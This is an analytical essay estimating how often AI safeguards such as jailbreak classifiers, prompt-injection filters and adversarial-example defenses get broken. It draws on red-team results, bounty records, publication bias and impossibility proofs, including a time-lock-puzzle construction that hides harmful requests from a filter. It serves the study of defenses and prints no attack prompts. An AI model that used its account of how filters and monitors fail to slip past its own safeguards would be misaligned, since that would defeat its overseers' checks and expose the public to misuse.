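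All these figures are values of *R* in the formula above. They are measured from when a friendly researcher reports the problem, so they give no information about *D*, the time a hostile user could go unnoticed. *D* could be long because, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports, detectors get worse as new jailbreaks diverge from the ones in their training data. The paper proposes continuous retraining and an active search for new types of attack.

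Some evidence shows that monitoring catches real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. But a list of caught attackers can't show how many went undetected.

One failure involved no attacker and lasted much longer than any of these repairs took. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Because they were contractors, the gap was less dangerous than the same failure on the public product would have been, but it still removed one of the layers for eleven months. Cunningham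 and colleagues had already warned that software faults can act as jailbreaks, and red teaming the classifier itself would not have found this one.

### Relying on the developers' word

Nearly all the evidence that monitoring and patching work comes from the companies that sell the models. They choose which incidents to describe, and only they can see the traffic. Anthropic's estimate of one day in five to ten is a forecast it made when it was about to release its own models, and Anthropic defines what counts as "highly effective".

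Anthropic disclosed the missing classifiers itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the company's August report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Moderate reassurance is sensible because such disclosures make deliberate concealment less likely but don't help with attacks the company never noticed.

Independent testers have mostly studied whether they can break a system, and their results support only part of the developers' case. OpenAI fixed particular jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 between rounds of AISI's testing, but others remained, so *G* may be short for testers with AISI's level of skill and access. AISI's results don't show how soon OpenAI would have noticed a criminal using the same jailbreaks.

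With the developer's permission, an outsider could measure this by using known jailbreaks on the live product, without telling the monitoring team when, and timing the response. Anthropic has said it will run its monitoring classifiers on bounty traffic to see how well they identify people who get past the defenses. If it published the delays and the share of successful attackers it missed, outsiders could estimate *D*. Until then, a record of fast repairs is a reason to expect that publicly known jailbreaks won't last long, but only a weak reason to think that a careful attacker with a private one would be caught.

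## Which defenses get attacked and which results get published

Academic researchers choose which defenses to attack and which attempts to write up. Some of these choices make defenses look weaker in the published record than they are, and others make defenses look stronger.

### Two counts of the same defenses

Suppose researchers have proposed 100 defenses, of which 70 are breakable and 30 are sound. For each breakable defense, there is a 50% chance that somebody breaks it and publishes the result. For each sound one, there is a 5% chance that somebody attacks it, fails and publishes the failure. On average, the literature will contain 35 breaks and 1.5 failed attacks, so a reader will conclude that about 96% of attacked defenses break.

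Another reader might look for a published break of each of the 100 defenses, find 35, and count the rest as survivors. This reader would report a break rate of 35%. Both figures come from the same facts, and both are far from the true rate of 70%.

More generally, let *b* be the share of defenses that are breakable, *p* the chance that a breakable one gets a published break, and *q* the chance that a sound one gets a published failed attack. The break rate among defenses with a published attack is

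$$\frac{bp}{bp+(1-b)q}$$

and the rate among all defenses is *bp*. If *p* is ten times *q*, as in the example, the published rate reveals little about *b*. It would be 87% if only 40 of the 100 defenses were breakable and 99% if 90 were. If *p* and *q* were equal, the published rate would be accurate. The values in the example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI defenses, but there is some evidence about what affects them.

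### How attackers choose targets

Attackers sometimes choose a defense because they suspect it is weak. Tramèr and colleagues gave a reason for each of their thirteen choices. They picked one detector partly because it relied on what they called a "common misconception" about adversarial examples, and another defense because it deliberately destroys its gradient, an approach researchers had already called fundamentally flawed. An expert who chooses targets for such reasons will probably break more of them than one who chooses at random. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to teach people how to attack defenses, so it made sense to choose instructive failures, but thirteen breaks out of thirteen is a poor estimate of the break rate for all defenses.

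They also chose only one defense if several used the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. This rule affects the break rate because adversarial training, the idea that has held up best, has dozens of variants. If 30 papers on adversarial training all held up and ten papers with ten other ideas all broke, the break rate would be 25% by paper and 91% by idea. Both rates are correct, but the rate by idea is more relevant to a developer whose safeguard uses a new idea.

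Attackers also need code or a model they can run. Every defense in Tramèr and colleagues' sample had public code or a developer who supplied it on request. Croce and Hein had to leave out defenses whose developers didn't reply or couldn't provide a model or code. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Developers who doubt their own defense may be less willing to share it, which would make the missing defenses weaker than those in the record, but some developers may have lost the files.

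Well-known defenses attract repeated attacks. At least five teams have attacked Circuit Breakers. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses, and another team had already published a very similar attack on one of them. The samples attacked by Zhan and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues, and Li and colleagues total 24 defenses, but at most 21 of these are different. All 24 broke, so removing the duplicates leaves the break rate at 100% but reduces the number of separate cases behind it. Defenses that survive can also appear twice, as the Madry model does in the samples of Croce and Hein and of Athalye and colleagues.

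### Why failed attacks rarely appear in print

Publication bias occurs when a study's results affect its chance of publication. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) attributes this bias in machine learning to researchers' reluctance to report negative results and journals' preference for positive ones. It is hard to tell how much each contributes. *Position* (2024), which urges machine-learning researchers to publish more negative results, likewise points to gatekeeping and incentives for positive findings. One exception it mentions is a NeurIPS conference workshop devoted to unexpected negative results.

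Neither paper measured how many failed attacks on defenses go unpublished. The closest evidence from security concerns the quality of published work. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware detection and network intrusion. Every paper had at least three of the methodological problems the study checked for. Acceptance at a good conference is therefore weak evidence that a paper's tests were sound, but the study didn't cover work that the conferences rejected or that researchers never submitted.

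Few failed attacks are likely to be published in this field, partly because they are hard to interpret. The defense may be sound, or the attacker may have lacked skill or given up too soon. Reviewers can't easily tell which, so a paper that reports only "we could not break it" gives them little to judge. Tramèr and colleagues add that even papers about successful attacks usually show only the final attack and omit the failed attempts. Readers therefore can't tell whether a typical break took one attempt or fifty, and knowing this would help them judge how much a short test by the developer is worth.

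Many breaks probably go unpublished as well. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually don't regard breaking a single defense as a contribution. Published attack papers tend to identify a new kind of failure and break eight or more defenses at once, so a student who breaks only one may have nowhere to publish the result. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* also cites evidence that negative results are less likely to be published even when they correct errors in earlier studies, as a break does. Both *p* and *q* are therefore probably low, but the published rate depends on their ratio, and a break is surely still easier to publish than a failed attack.

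### Defenses that nobody attacks

Carlini and colleagues also provide the best available evidence on how few defenses researchers re-evaluate. They searched 612,495 preprints from ten years and used automated filters to find 1,652 papers that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. From these they hand-picked 211 that definitely did, had public code and were reasonably different from one another. They also noted that later studies had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses were ineffective.

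The thirty papers with an outside test are about 2% of the 1,652 and 14% of the 211. Both percentages are inexact because the larger group includes papers that turned out not to propose a defense, and the smaller one leaves out real defenses that had no public code or closely resembled others. Adding all 35 papers in Croce and Hein's study would raise the 2% to about 4%, though some of them are probably already among the thirty. Most defenses have therefore never faced an outside attack, so they have had no chance to fail one.

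Researchers could no longer attack many of the published defenses without a lot of repair work. Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code for all 211 defenses, spending a few hours on each, and succeeded for only 46. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Carlini and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the papers contained errors. But nobody can break a defense that nobody can run, so a careless count would record the other 165 as unbroken.

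The same caution applies to products. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues fooled current commercial models with image attacks that researchers had known about for over a decade, so the lack of earlier published breaks did not mean the models were robust.

### How the main studies chose their samples

These biases affect a sample least when researchers choose its contents by a rule set in advance. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors, which left them little room to favor weak ones. Athalye and colleagues took every ICLR 2018 defense that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine (78%) failed at least partly. Including the three defenses they left out would make the rate 58% if all three were sound and 83% if all three were breakable.

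Those figures are lower than the 100% in the hand-picked samples, as we would expect if choosing targets inflates the rate. But there were only nine defenses, so even if we treat them as a random sample of similar defenses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40% to 97%. The nine had also passed peer review, so they may have been better than the average proposal.

Carlini and Wagner had almost as little choice of targets, and they broke all ten detectors. Selection therefore can't explain away the record for image defenses, since most failed even when researchers had little say in which ones they attacked. There is no comparable sample for language models. Zhan and colleagues looked for a "representative and practical subset" of defenses, and Nasr and colleagues chose well-known ones, so neither study provides an unbiased break rate.

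Croce and Hein tested the broadest sample of image defenses and found few large drops in robust accuracy. But their sample included many variants of adversarial training, and they didn't build a separate attack for each model, so their result doesn't show that the other studies picked unusually bad defenses.

| Study | How the researchers chose | What they left out | Likely effect on the break rate |
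|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | First seven papers on detectors | Later detectors | Small |
| Athalye and colleagues | All defenses of one kind at one conference | Two with proofs, one claiming only black-box robustness | Slightly raised, if defenses with proofs should count |
| Tramèr and colleagues | One defense per idea, from three conferences | Similar defenses | Raised |
| Croce and Hein | Models they could get from recent conference papers | Defenses with no model or code available | Unclear |
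| Zhan and colleagues | Representative types of defense that suited their agents | Some known types | Unclear |
| Nasr and colleagues | Well-known defenses from four families | System designs such as CaMeL | Raised |

### Automated re-evaluation

Automation could largely remove the need to choose which defenses to attack, because a program can attack every defense on a list and record every failure. AutoAttack made this possible for image classifiers, but it runs the same attacks on every defense. In AutoAdvExBench, an AI agent writes a new attack for each defense, which is closer to what Tramèr and colleagues say a proper test requires.

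The agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them. The defense counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from the 46 papers whose code still ran. It also contains 24 simplified versions of published defenses, which Google researchers wrote as exercises for people learning to attack them.

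In March 2025, the best single agent on the real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defenses, or about 21%. The most recent results appear to be in the conference version of the paper, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published that July. By then Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%, and several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Current agents could probably score well above that. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones, and argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum test for any new defense.

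Agents often failed for reasons unrelated to robustness, so the 37% doesn't measure how many defenses are breakable. The agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defenses running in the form it needed, and obtained gradients for only 22. No agent in the March tests broke any of the 16 defenses written with an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Leaving those out would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result from 22% (11 of 51) to 31% (11 of 35). Giving agents the paper that described a successful attack didn't significantly improve their results.

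Human attackers may prefer defenses that look weak. Automation replaces that selection with another kind, since these agents did best on defenses with clean, recent code. Carlini and colleagues also warn that their versions of some defenses may be simplified or poorly tuned, so beating one does not prove that the original is broken.

Still, the benchmark reports results for every defense on its list, including those the agents failed to break, which the literature rarely does. In March 2025 the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so one attempt on each of the 211 would have cost less than $800, provided the code ran. A conference could avoid the problem of old code by running such agents on every defense it accepts and publishing all the results. The break rate for that year's papers would then no longer depend on which ones interested an attacker.

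### Breaks that stay private

For deployed systems, the unpublished results are more often successful attacks. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounties signed nondisclosure agreements, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. The Amazon finding about Claude Fable 5 might never have become public if the government had not acted on it. Criminals who find a working jailbreak have a strong reason to keep it secret, because the developer would block it if it became public.

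Developers may also prefer to publish good news. Suppose private testers attack 100 production safeguards and break 70. If the developers publish all 30 failed attacks but only 21 of the breaks, the published break rate will be 41%. In the earlier example, the same true rate of 70% appeared as 96% in the academic literature. A reader who compared the two published rates would conclude that production safeguards were much stronger than academic defenses, even though the true break rates were the same.

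The three-in-ten figure is invented, and outsiders have no good way to estimate the real one because they can't count undisclosed results. Delays in disclosure are easier to observe. For example, eight months passed before Anthropic reported the universal jailbreaks of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet system.

### Whether production systems are selected for strength

Developers could reply that deployed safeguards are screened more strictly than published ones. Researchers can publish any idea that looks promising, whereas a company deploys a safeguard only after it passes serious tests. If those tests remove the weak candidates, deployed safeguards should be better than the average proposal.

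This is partly right, but all thirteen academic defenses in Tramèr and colleagues' sample had also passed their makers' tests and peer review. Passing a test therefore distinguishes products from research defenses only if the companies' tests are better at finding flaws. The largest developers' tests probably are better, since few academics can pay outsiders to attack a defense for thousands of hours. A smaller company that buys a filter and tries it on a public set of old jailbreaks has no such advantage.

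The share of remaining defenses that are breakable also depends on what developers do after a failed test. In the first example, 70 of the 100 defenses are breakable. If a test catches half of those 70 and the developers abandon them, 35 breakable and 30 sound defenses remain, and the breakable share falls from 70% to 54%. But companies usually repair a safeguard and test it again. If each repair blocks only the attack that the testers found, every breakable safeguard will eventually pass while remaining breakable in some other way, and the share will still be 70%.

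Real repairs fall between those extremes. Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers after the 2025 jailbreaks probably removed some underlying weaknesses. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after fixing particular jailbreaks, even though AISI expected to find more. Companies therefore don't always require a safeguard to pass every test before they deploy it.

Companies also select safeguards for reasons other than strength, because a product must be cheap to run and must not annoy too many customers. Anthropic's first prototype withstood its bug bounty but refused too many ordinary requests to be sold as a product. Participants broke the more usable demo version within a week.

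## Choosing the reference class

The break rate would depend on which defenses we counted even if every attack on every defense were published. Suppose a large developer announces a production classifier that screens a chatbot's conversations for help with biological weapons. The classifier is a machine-learning defense, a filter around a language model, a safeguard for one narrow and dangerous subject, and a security mechanism. Each description puts it in a different set of past cases, and the sets have different failure rates.

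### An old problem about probability

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis asks whether he should move there. Both statistics are correct and apply to him, but they support opposite advice.

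The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. For Venn's patient, that would be English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, if anyone had counted enough of them. Narrowness and reliability conflict, because every added detail makes the class more like the case but leaves fewer members to count. There may also be no single narrowest class. If records exist for English people and for people with tuberculosis, but not for English people with tuberculosis, Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which to use.

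Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also arises for people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, although many philosophers had thought it arose only for those who define probability as a frequency. Someone still needs a reason to hold one degree of belief rather than another, and any theory detailed enough to guide that choice runs into the same problem. Hájek proposed treating every probability as conditional. A safeguard then has one probability of failing given that it is a language-model filter and another given that it is a production classifier, and the two don't contradict each other. He conceded that we still have to decide which one to act on.

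### The outside view

Research on prediction gives a practical reason to look for a reference class, even an imperfect one. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished "singular" information about the case at hand from "distributional" information about how similar cases turned out. They found that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. A building project can be late for many reasons, each unlikely, and planners who consider them one at a time underestimate the chance that at least one will occur. A developer who checks a classifier against a list of known attacks can make the same mistake.

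In the 1970s, Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook in Israel. The team members expected to finish in about two years. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The book took eight more years. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on similar teams a fluke and says the method works only "if the reference class is properly chosen". The 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* links overly optimistic forecasts to the habit of treating each problem as unique.

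Better evidence comes from four geopolitical forecasting tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. The organizers gave a random selection of forecasters up to an hour of training, which included how to use base rates. Each year, the trained forecasters were 6% to 12% more accurate than the others. In the last year, forecasts were also more accurate when people explained them with a comparison class. Neither result isolates the effect of base rates, because the training also covered other skills and people chose when to use a comparison class.

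Critics object that almost any comparison can pass as an outside view. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the term is easily abused and now covers so many methods that people should use more precise words instead. Someone who expects a safeguard to fail could pick five notorious failures, call them the reference class and report a failure rate of 100%. That would be only an analogy, because a base rate requires a membership rule chosen without looking at the outcomes.

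People can abuse narrow classes just as easily. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein criticizes a claim that no known attack of a certain kind threatens ML-KEM, a new encryption standard. He shows that each of the claim's qualifiers excludes a group of known attacks, such as those that exploit faulty software. He argues that if someone chooses the criteria to exclude every known attack, the claim has no content. One could likewise say, truthfully, that no bounty participant has ever found a universal jailbreak for a weapons classifier that includes a probe. But that class has only one published member, Anthropic's production version on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the word "probe" excludes every version that broke.

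### Five candidate classes

Within machine learning, the broadest reference class for the biology classifier is all published defenses that outsiders have attacked. The samples of Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues contain 32 defenses, of which 30 failed by the standards of those studies. The three main language-model samples add at most 21 different defenses, all of which failed. That makes 51 failures among 53 defenses, or 96%, which is probably too high because attackers chose many of the targets.

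Nasr and colleagues argue for this broad class. They describe jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of a problem that researchers had already studied in images for a decade. They also cite similar failures elsewhere in machine learning, including those of defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) and of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. But the members of this class have little in common beyond being defenses. They range from programs that clean up photographs to sentences that developers add to a prompt.

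Learned filters for language models are more like the biology classifier. At least six have faced adaptive attacks: the four in Nasr and colleagues' sample, the filter for unnatural text that Zhan and colleagues tested, and JBShield. For each of the six, the best attack succeeded more than half the time in at least one setting. Most were small filters against prompt injection, and their developers had far less to spend on them than a leading AI company would.

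A still narrower class contains only production classifiers for catastrophic subjects. Attackers found universal jailbreaks for four (67%) of the six versions of Anthropic's weapons classifiers with published results. The 95% confidence interval would run from 22% to 96% even if the six cases were independent, and they are not, because one company built them and reused much of the design. Anthropic argues that such classifiers are easier to defend because their scope is narrow. Outside evidence also supports separating them from other safeguards, since Davies's team needed far longer to break a model for biological misuse than for other harmful requests.

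One could instead group systems by who attacked them. AISI's red team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but has not published how many that is. If it tested ten, and they were typical of the systems we care about, we could be 95% confident that it would find one for at least 74% of such systems. If it tested 30, the figure would be 90%. Davies says the team found attacks on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, so this class overlaps with the previous one and the two records can't count as separate evidence.

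The widest class contains security mechanisms of every kind, including ciphers. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) covers all 69 complete proposals that NIST posted in 2017 for encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Researchers publicly broke 20 of them, or 29%, before NIST chose the second-round candidates in January 2019. An earlier analysis estimated that about a third of the 15 candidates for AES, the standard cipher NIST adopted in 2001, were broken within 12 months. Both lists were complete before anyone knew the outcomes, which is rare in the record of AI defenses.

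| Reference class | Cases | How alike they are | Share that failed | Support for using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published defenses that outsiders attacked | About 53 | Very mixed | 96% | Nasr and colleagues: all are versions of one problem |
| Learned filters for language models | At least 6 | Similar method, mostly for a different threat | 100% | Same basic design as a production classifier |
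| Production classifiers for weapons | 6 | Very similar, all from one company | 67% | Anthropic: narrow scope makes defense easier |
| Systems that AISI attacked | Not published | All leading systems, in several domains | 100% | Davies: skilled attackers still succeed every time |
| Candidate ciphers | 84 | Similar to one another, unlike classifiers | About 30% in roughly the first year | Bernstein: complete lists with exact criteria |

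### What the percentages measure

The percentages in the table measure different kinds of failure. For most of the published defenses, failure meant that an attack succeeded far more often than their makers had reported. For the weapons classifiers and AISI's systems, it meant that someone found a universal jailbreak.

Bernstein counts a proposal as broken if breaking it is easier than trying every AES key of the shortest standard length. NIST estimated that this search would take 2¹⁴³ basic computing operations, a 44-digit number. An attack could need trillions of times fewer operations and still be far beyond what anyone can carry out, so a cipher can count as broken long before anyone can read a message encrypted with it. The failure rate for ciphers would have been lower if Bernstein had counted only practical attacks. But he also counted every unclear case as unbroken, and he warns that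 the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing dissimilar cases by changing the quantity being forecast. Development costs in two industries may be hard to compare, but a forecaster can compare the percentages by which projects exceeded their budgets. The equivalent for defenses is the gap between the result the makers reported and the result outsiders achieved. This gap was very large for most of Nasr and colleagues' twelve targets but only three percentage points for the Madry model. Its size seems to depend more on how well the makers tested the defense than on whether the defense protects images or text.

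This measure works less well for a cautious developer. Anthropic says that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, so finding one would confirm its forecast. The biology classifier's developer may likewise claim only that a jailbreak would take a long time to find. We then need a reference class of defenses with data on how much effort it took to break them, which excludes most of the academic record.

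### When a record applies to a new case

A failure rate is a better guide to a new case when the new case shares the cause of the past failures. Suppose most of the twelve-year-old cars that failed inspection had rusted brake lines. The failure rate for cars of that age would then be a poor guide to a twelve-year-old car that had spent its life in a desert.

Poor testing was a common problem with the AI defenses on record, but it mostly explains why their makers reported such good results. A defense that fails under a stronger attack was vulnerable before anyone ran that attack. If the biology classifier has had thousands of hours of skilled red teaming, its developer's claims deserve more trust than those of a team that ran ten steps of a standard attack, but the classifier may still have the same underlying weakness as the broken defenses.

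One likely source of that weakness is the mistakes learned classifiers make on inputs unlike their training data. An attacker can search for those inputs, however rare they are in ordinary use. This would explain failures in both images and text, and it applies to the biology classifier too, since that is also learned. Its training data may be broader, because developers can generate examples of many subjects and styles. But many prompts from Anthropic's first bounty got past its classifier until the company retrained it, so gaps probably remain.

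The attacker also moves second. A developer has to choose and release a classifier, and attackers can then design inputs for it. This applies only partly to production systems, because the developer can respond with a patch. Davies doubts that patching is enough to stop dedicated attackers, and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it". AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6, despite OpenAI's repairs, support that view.

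Moving second doesn't guarantee that an attacker will succeed, however. Attackers move second against ciphers too, and AES has lasted for a quarter of a century without a practical break. But cipher designers have two advantages over classifier developers. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key and barely affects the user, whereas a stricter classifier threshold blocks more legitimate requests. Cipher designers can also define exactly what an attacker must be prevented from doing, while a classifier has to recognize harmful help in any wording. The survival of AES is therefore weak evidence that a learned classifier will survive.

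### Theoretical limits on filters

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. If these proofs applied to the biology classifier, we could identify a shared cause of failure without counting cases.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a filter that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, such a filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks the rules. Many policies about what a text means or causes are not decidable, such as a rule against programs that would do something harmful when run. Every filter for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes.

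Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare, and Amer and colleagues say that their result puts no minimum on the average error rate. They add that a perfect filter can exist if outputs have a maximum length, as they do in any real product. They advise that a policy state the error rate it tolerates, for what kind of use and against which adversary.

Another proof concerns "wrappers", which rewrite prompts before the model sees them. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) show that no wrapper can make every output safe if it preserves usefulness and treats similar prompts similarly. Roughly, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must also leave some prompts on the boundary between safe and unsafe unchanged, because it can't suddenly switch to rewriting them. The result doesn't rule out better training, a different architecture or a defense that gives up some usefulness,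 as Anthropic's wide safety margin does. It also doesn't cover classifiers that block prompts instead of rewriting them.

The most relevant proof for the biology classifier is in Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. It concerns filters that have to be practical to run. They show that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fixed amount of time and that nobody can speed up by using more computers. The standard example is

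$$f(n,r)=r^{\,2^{t}} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut to the answer. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square *r* and its successors *t* times in a row. A harmful request locked behind such a puzzle looks random to a filter that doesn't have time to solve it, but a model with more time can read it.

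Besides the difficulty of the puzzle, the theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and can't access the model's internals during use, and that the model is specially built to find and solve the puzzles. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They mention the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in an attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. That example is a good reason not to dismiss theoretical flaws, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models have this one.

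Anthropic's production classifier meets the assumption about speed but not the one about access, because its probe reads the model's activations. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that check answers, even when the filter is slower than the model. But that result applies only when harm is hard to recognize, and they say such filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Biological misuse probably falls between these two cases, since FAR.AI's automated graders often missed successful biology jailbreaks.

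These proofs support the claim that some bypass exists for most filters, which developers already concede, but they don't show how long an attacker would need to find one. The gap in ability between a model and its filter is still a plausible shared cause, since capable models can sometimes decode text that a weaker filter can't.

### The case for the broad class

The strongest reason to use all published defenses is that people have treated new kinds of defense as exceptions before, and they were usually wrong. In 2017, ten detectors of adversarial examples looked like a new kind of defense because they didn't have to label an altered image correctly. A forecaster who considered only detectors would have had almost no record to consult, while one who considered earlier image defenses would have had reason to expect the detectors to fail, and all ten did. Language-model defenses later looked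 different from image defenses, but most of those that anyone attacked properly also failed.

Extrapolating from past failures would have been wrong about adversarial training, whose claim of partial robustness held up. Bernstein describes the same risk in cryptography, where such extrapolation can keep people from using weak systems but can also put them off secure ones. He also asks how much his own phrase "terrible track record" biases a reader's answer.

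The broad class is also harder to manipulate. A developer can always find a feature that no failed defense had, and with only a few cases nobody can check whether that feature matters.

### The case for the narrow class

People who favor the narrow class can point to large, measured differences in the effort attacks took. Bounty participants sent more than a thousand times as many queries for each universal jailbreak of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system as Nasr and colleagues' search usually needed to beat a research defense. The tasks differed, but a forecast that ignored a gap this large would be useless for predicting whether a particular attacker would succeed.

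Effort estimates based on the narrow class will probably become too high as attackers improve. This has happened even in cryptography. According to the cr.yp.to blog, a 2010 paper estimated that breaking one proposed system would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations, but a long series of later papers reduced the figure, usually by a small amount each time.

The choice of class matters less than the dispute suggests for estimating whether a universal jailbreak exists for the biology classifier. All four AI classes have failure rates of at least 67%, and only ciphers, which lack the likely causes of failure, have a much lower rate. Only the weapons classifiers and AISI's tests provide much information about how long a jailbreak would take to find. Reichenbach's rule favors these two classes for their similarity to the biology classifier, but it also requires reliable statistics, and theirs are barely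 reliable enough.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Bernstein suggests testing rules for extrapolation by comparing their predictions with the failures known some years later. Researchers could do this for safeguards by recording a forecast from each reference class on the day a product is released. The forecasts would need a deadline and a budget so that they could be proved wrong. Bernstein describes a model of cryptography in which every system is breakable given enough time, and points out that no result could contradict it, since the model assumes that any unbroken system only needs more time.

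Forecasts on which the reference classes disagree would be the most informative. For example, researchers could ask whether a skilled team with ordinary customer access will find a universal jailbreak for a new weapons classifier within 20 hours. The record of research defenses suggests that it will, but Anthropic's 2025 bounties suggest that it often won't, since universal jailbreaks took longer than that on average. A dozen such tests would give us a much better idea of which record to trust.

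A developer could also test the causes directly by giving equally skilled teams two copies of the same classifier, one left fixed and one patched after every discovery. If attackers kept finding new jailbreaks for the patched copy just as quickly, the ability to patch would be a poor reason to treat production systems as a separate class. If each new jailbreak took much longer to find than the last, that would be good evidence that the older record overstates the risk.

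## Turning the record into a number

Statisticians have standard tools for combining old cases, new cases and a test result into one probability. For a safeguard, the arithmetic takes only a few lines. The inputs are much harder to justify, and the answer depends heavily on some of them.

### Fixing the event

The calculation needs a precisely defined event. For a new biology classifier, the event could be that one skilled person with an ordinary customer account can find a universal jailbreak for the version released on a given date within 100 hours. The forecaster should also fix the grading rule in advance. The rule Cunningham and colleagues used for their bounties would do.

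"Could find" also needs a definition, because equally skilled attackers may differ in luck. We can call the classifier breakable if an attacker of the stated kind would succeed at least half the time, and let *p* be the probability that it is breakable.

Most of the academic studies set no such budget, so their break rates probably overestimate the chance of this event, even if research defenses and production classifiers are otherwise alike.

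### From counts to a probability

Let θ be the share of breakable systems in the reference class. The beta-binomial model describes our uncertainty about θ with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. If *x* of *n* cases turn out to be breaks, we add them to those numbers:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b)\ \longrightarrow\ \text{Beta}(a+x,\ b+n-x),\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

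The mean is also the probability that the next member of the class will break. The starting values of *a* and *b* act like breaks and survivals we had seen before counting. A common default, the Jeffreys prior, sets both to one half, so together they count as much as one imaginary case.

Five academic studies broke 50 of the 52 defenses they attacked: Carlini and Wagner broke 10 of 10, Athalye and colleagues 7 of 9, Tramèr and colleagues 13 of 13, Zhan and colleagues 8 of 8, and Nasr and colleagues 12 of 12. Updating a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior with these counts gives a Beta(50.5, 2.5) distribution for the break rate, with a mean of 0.95 and a 95% interval from 0.88 to 0.99.

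That interval is far too narrow. Two of the studies cover some of the same defenses, and Nicholas Carlini worked on four of the five, so the results partly measure what one group of attackers can do. If the 52 results count as only 13 independent ones, the mean barely changes, to 0.93, but the lower end of the interval falls to 0.75.

Selection is a different problem because it moves the mean. Carlini and Wagner, and Athalye and colleagues, had the least freedom to pick weak targets, and their two samples alone (17 breaks in 19) give a mean of 0.88. The correction could be much larger. If a break were ten times as likely to be published as a failed attack, as in the invented example earlier, we would divide the published odds of 25 to 1 by ten, leaving 2.5 to 1, or a break rate of 71%.

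### Discounting the academic record

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to use patients from an old trial in the analysis of a new one. The old patients are informative, but the hospitals and treatments may have changed. One solution is the power prior, which Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, explain along with several alternatives. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

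$$\pi(\theta)\ \propto\ L(\theta\mid\text{old data})^{\,w}\;\pi_0(\theta)$$

Here *L* is the probability of the old data for each possible value of θ, and π₀ is the prior we held before seeing any data. A weight *w* of 0 discards the old data, and a weight of 1 counts old cases as much as new ones. With counts, we multiply the old breaks and survivals by *w* before adding them. At a weight of one tenth, the 52 academic cases count as about five.

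Suppose testers have attacked four production systems and broken two. These numbers are invented, but a real sample would be about the same size. The table combines them with the academic record at three weights.

| Weight on the academic record | Academic cases, in effect | Probability that the next production system breaks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12–0.88 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.44–0.94 |
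| 1 | 52 | 0.92 | 0.84–0.98 |

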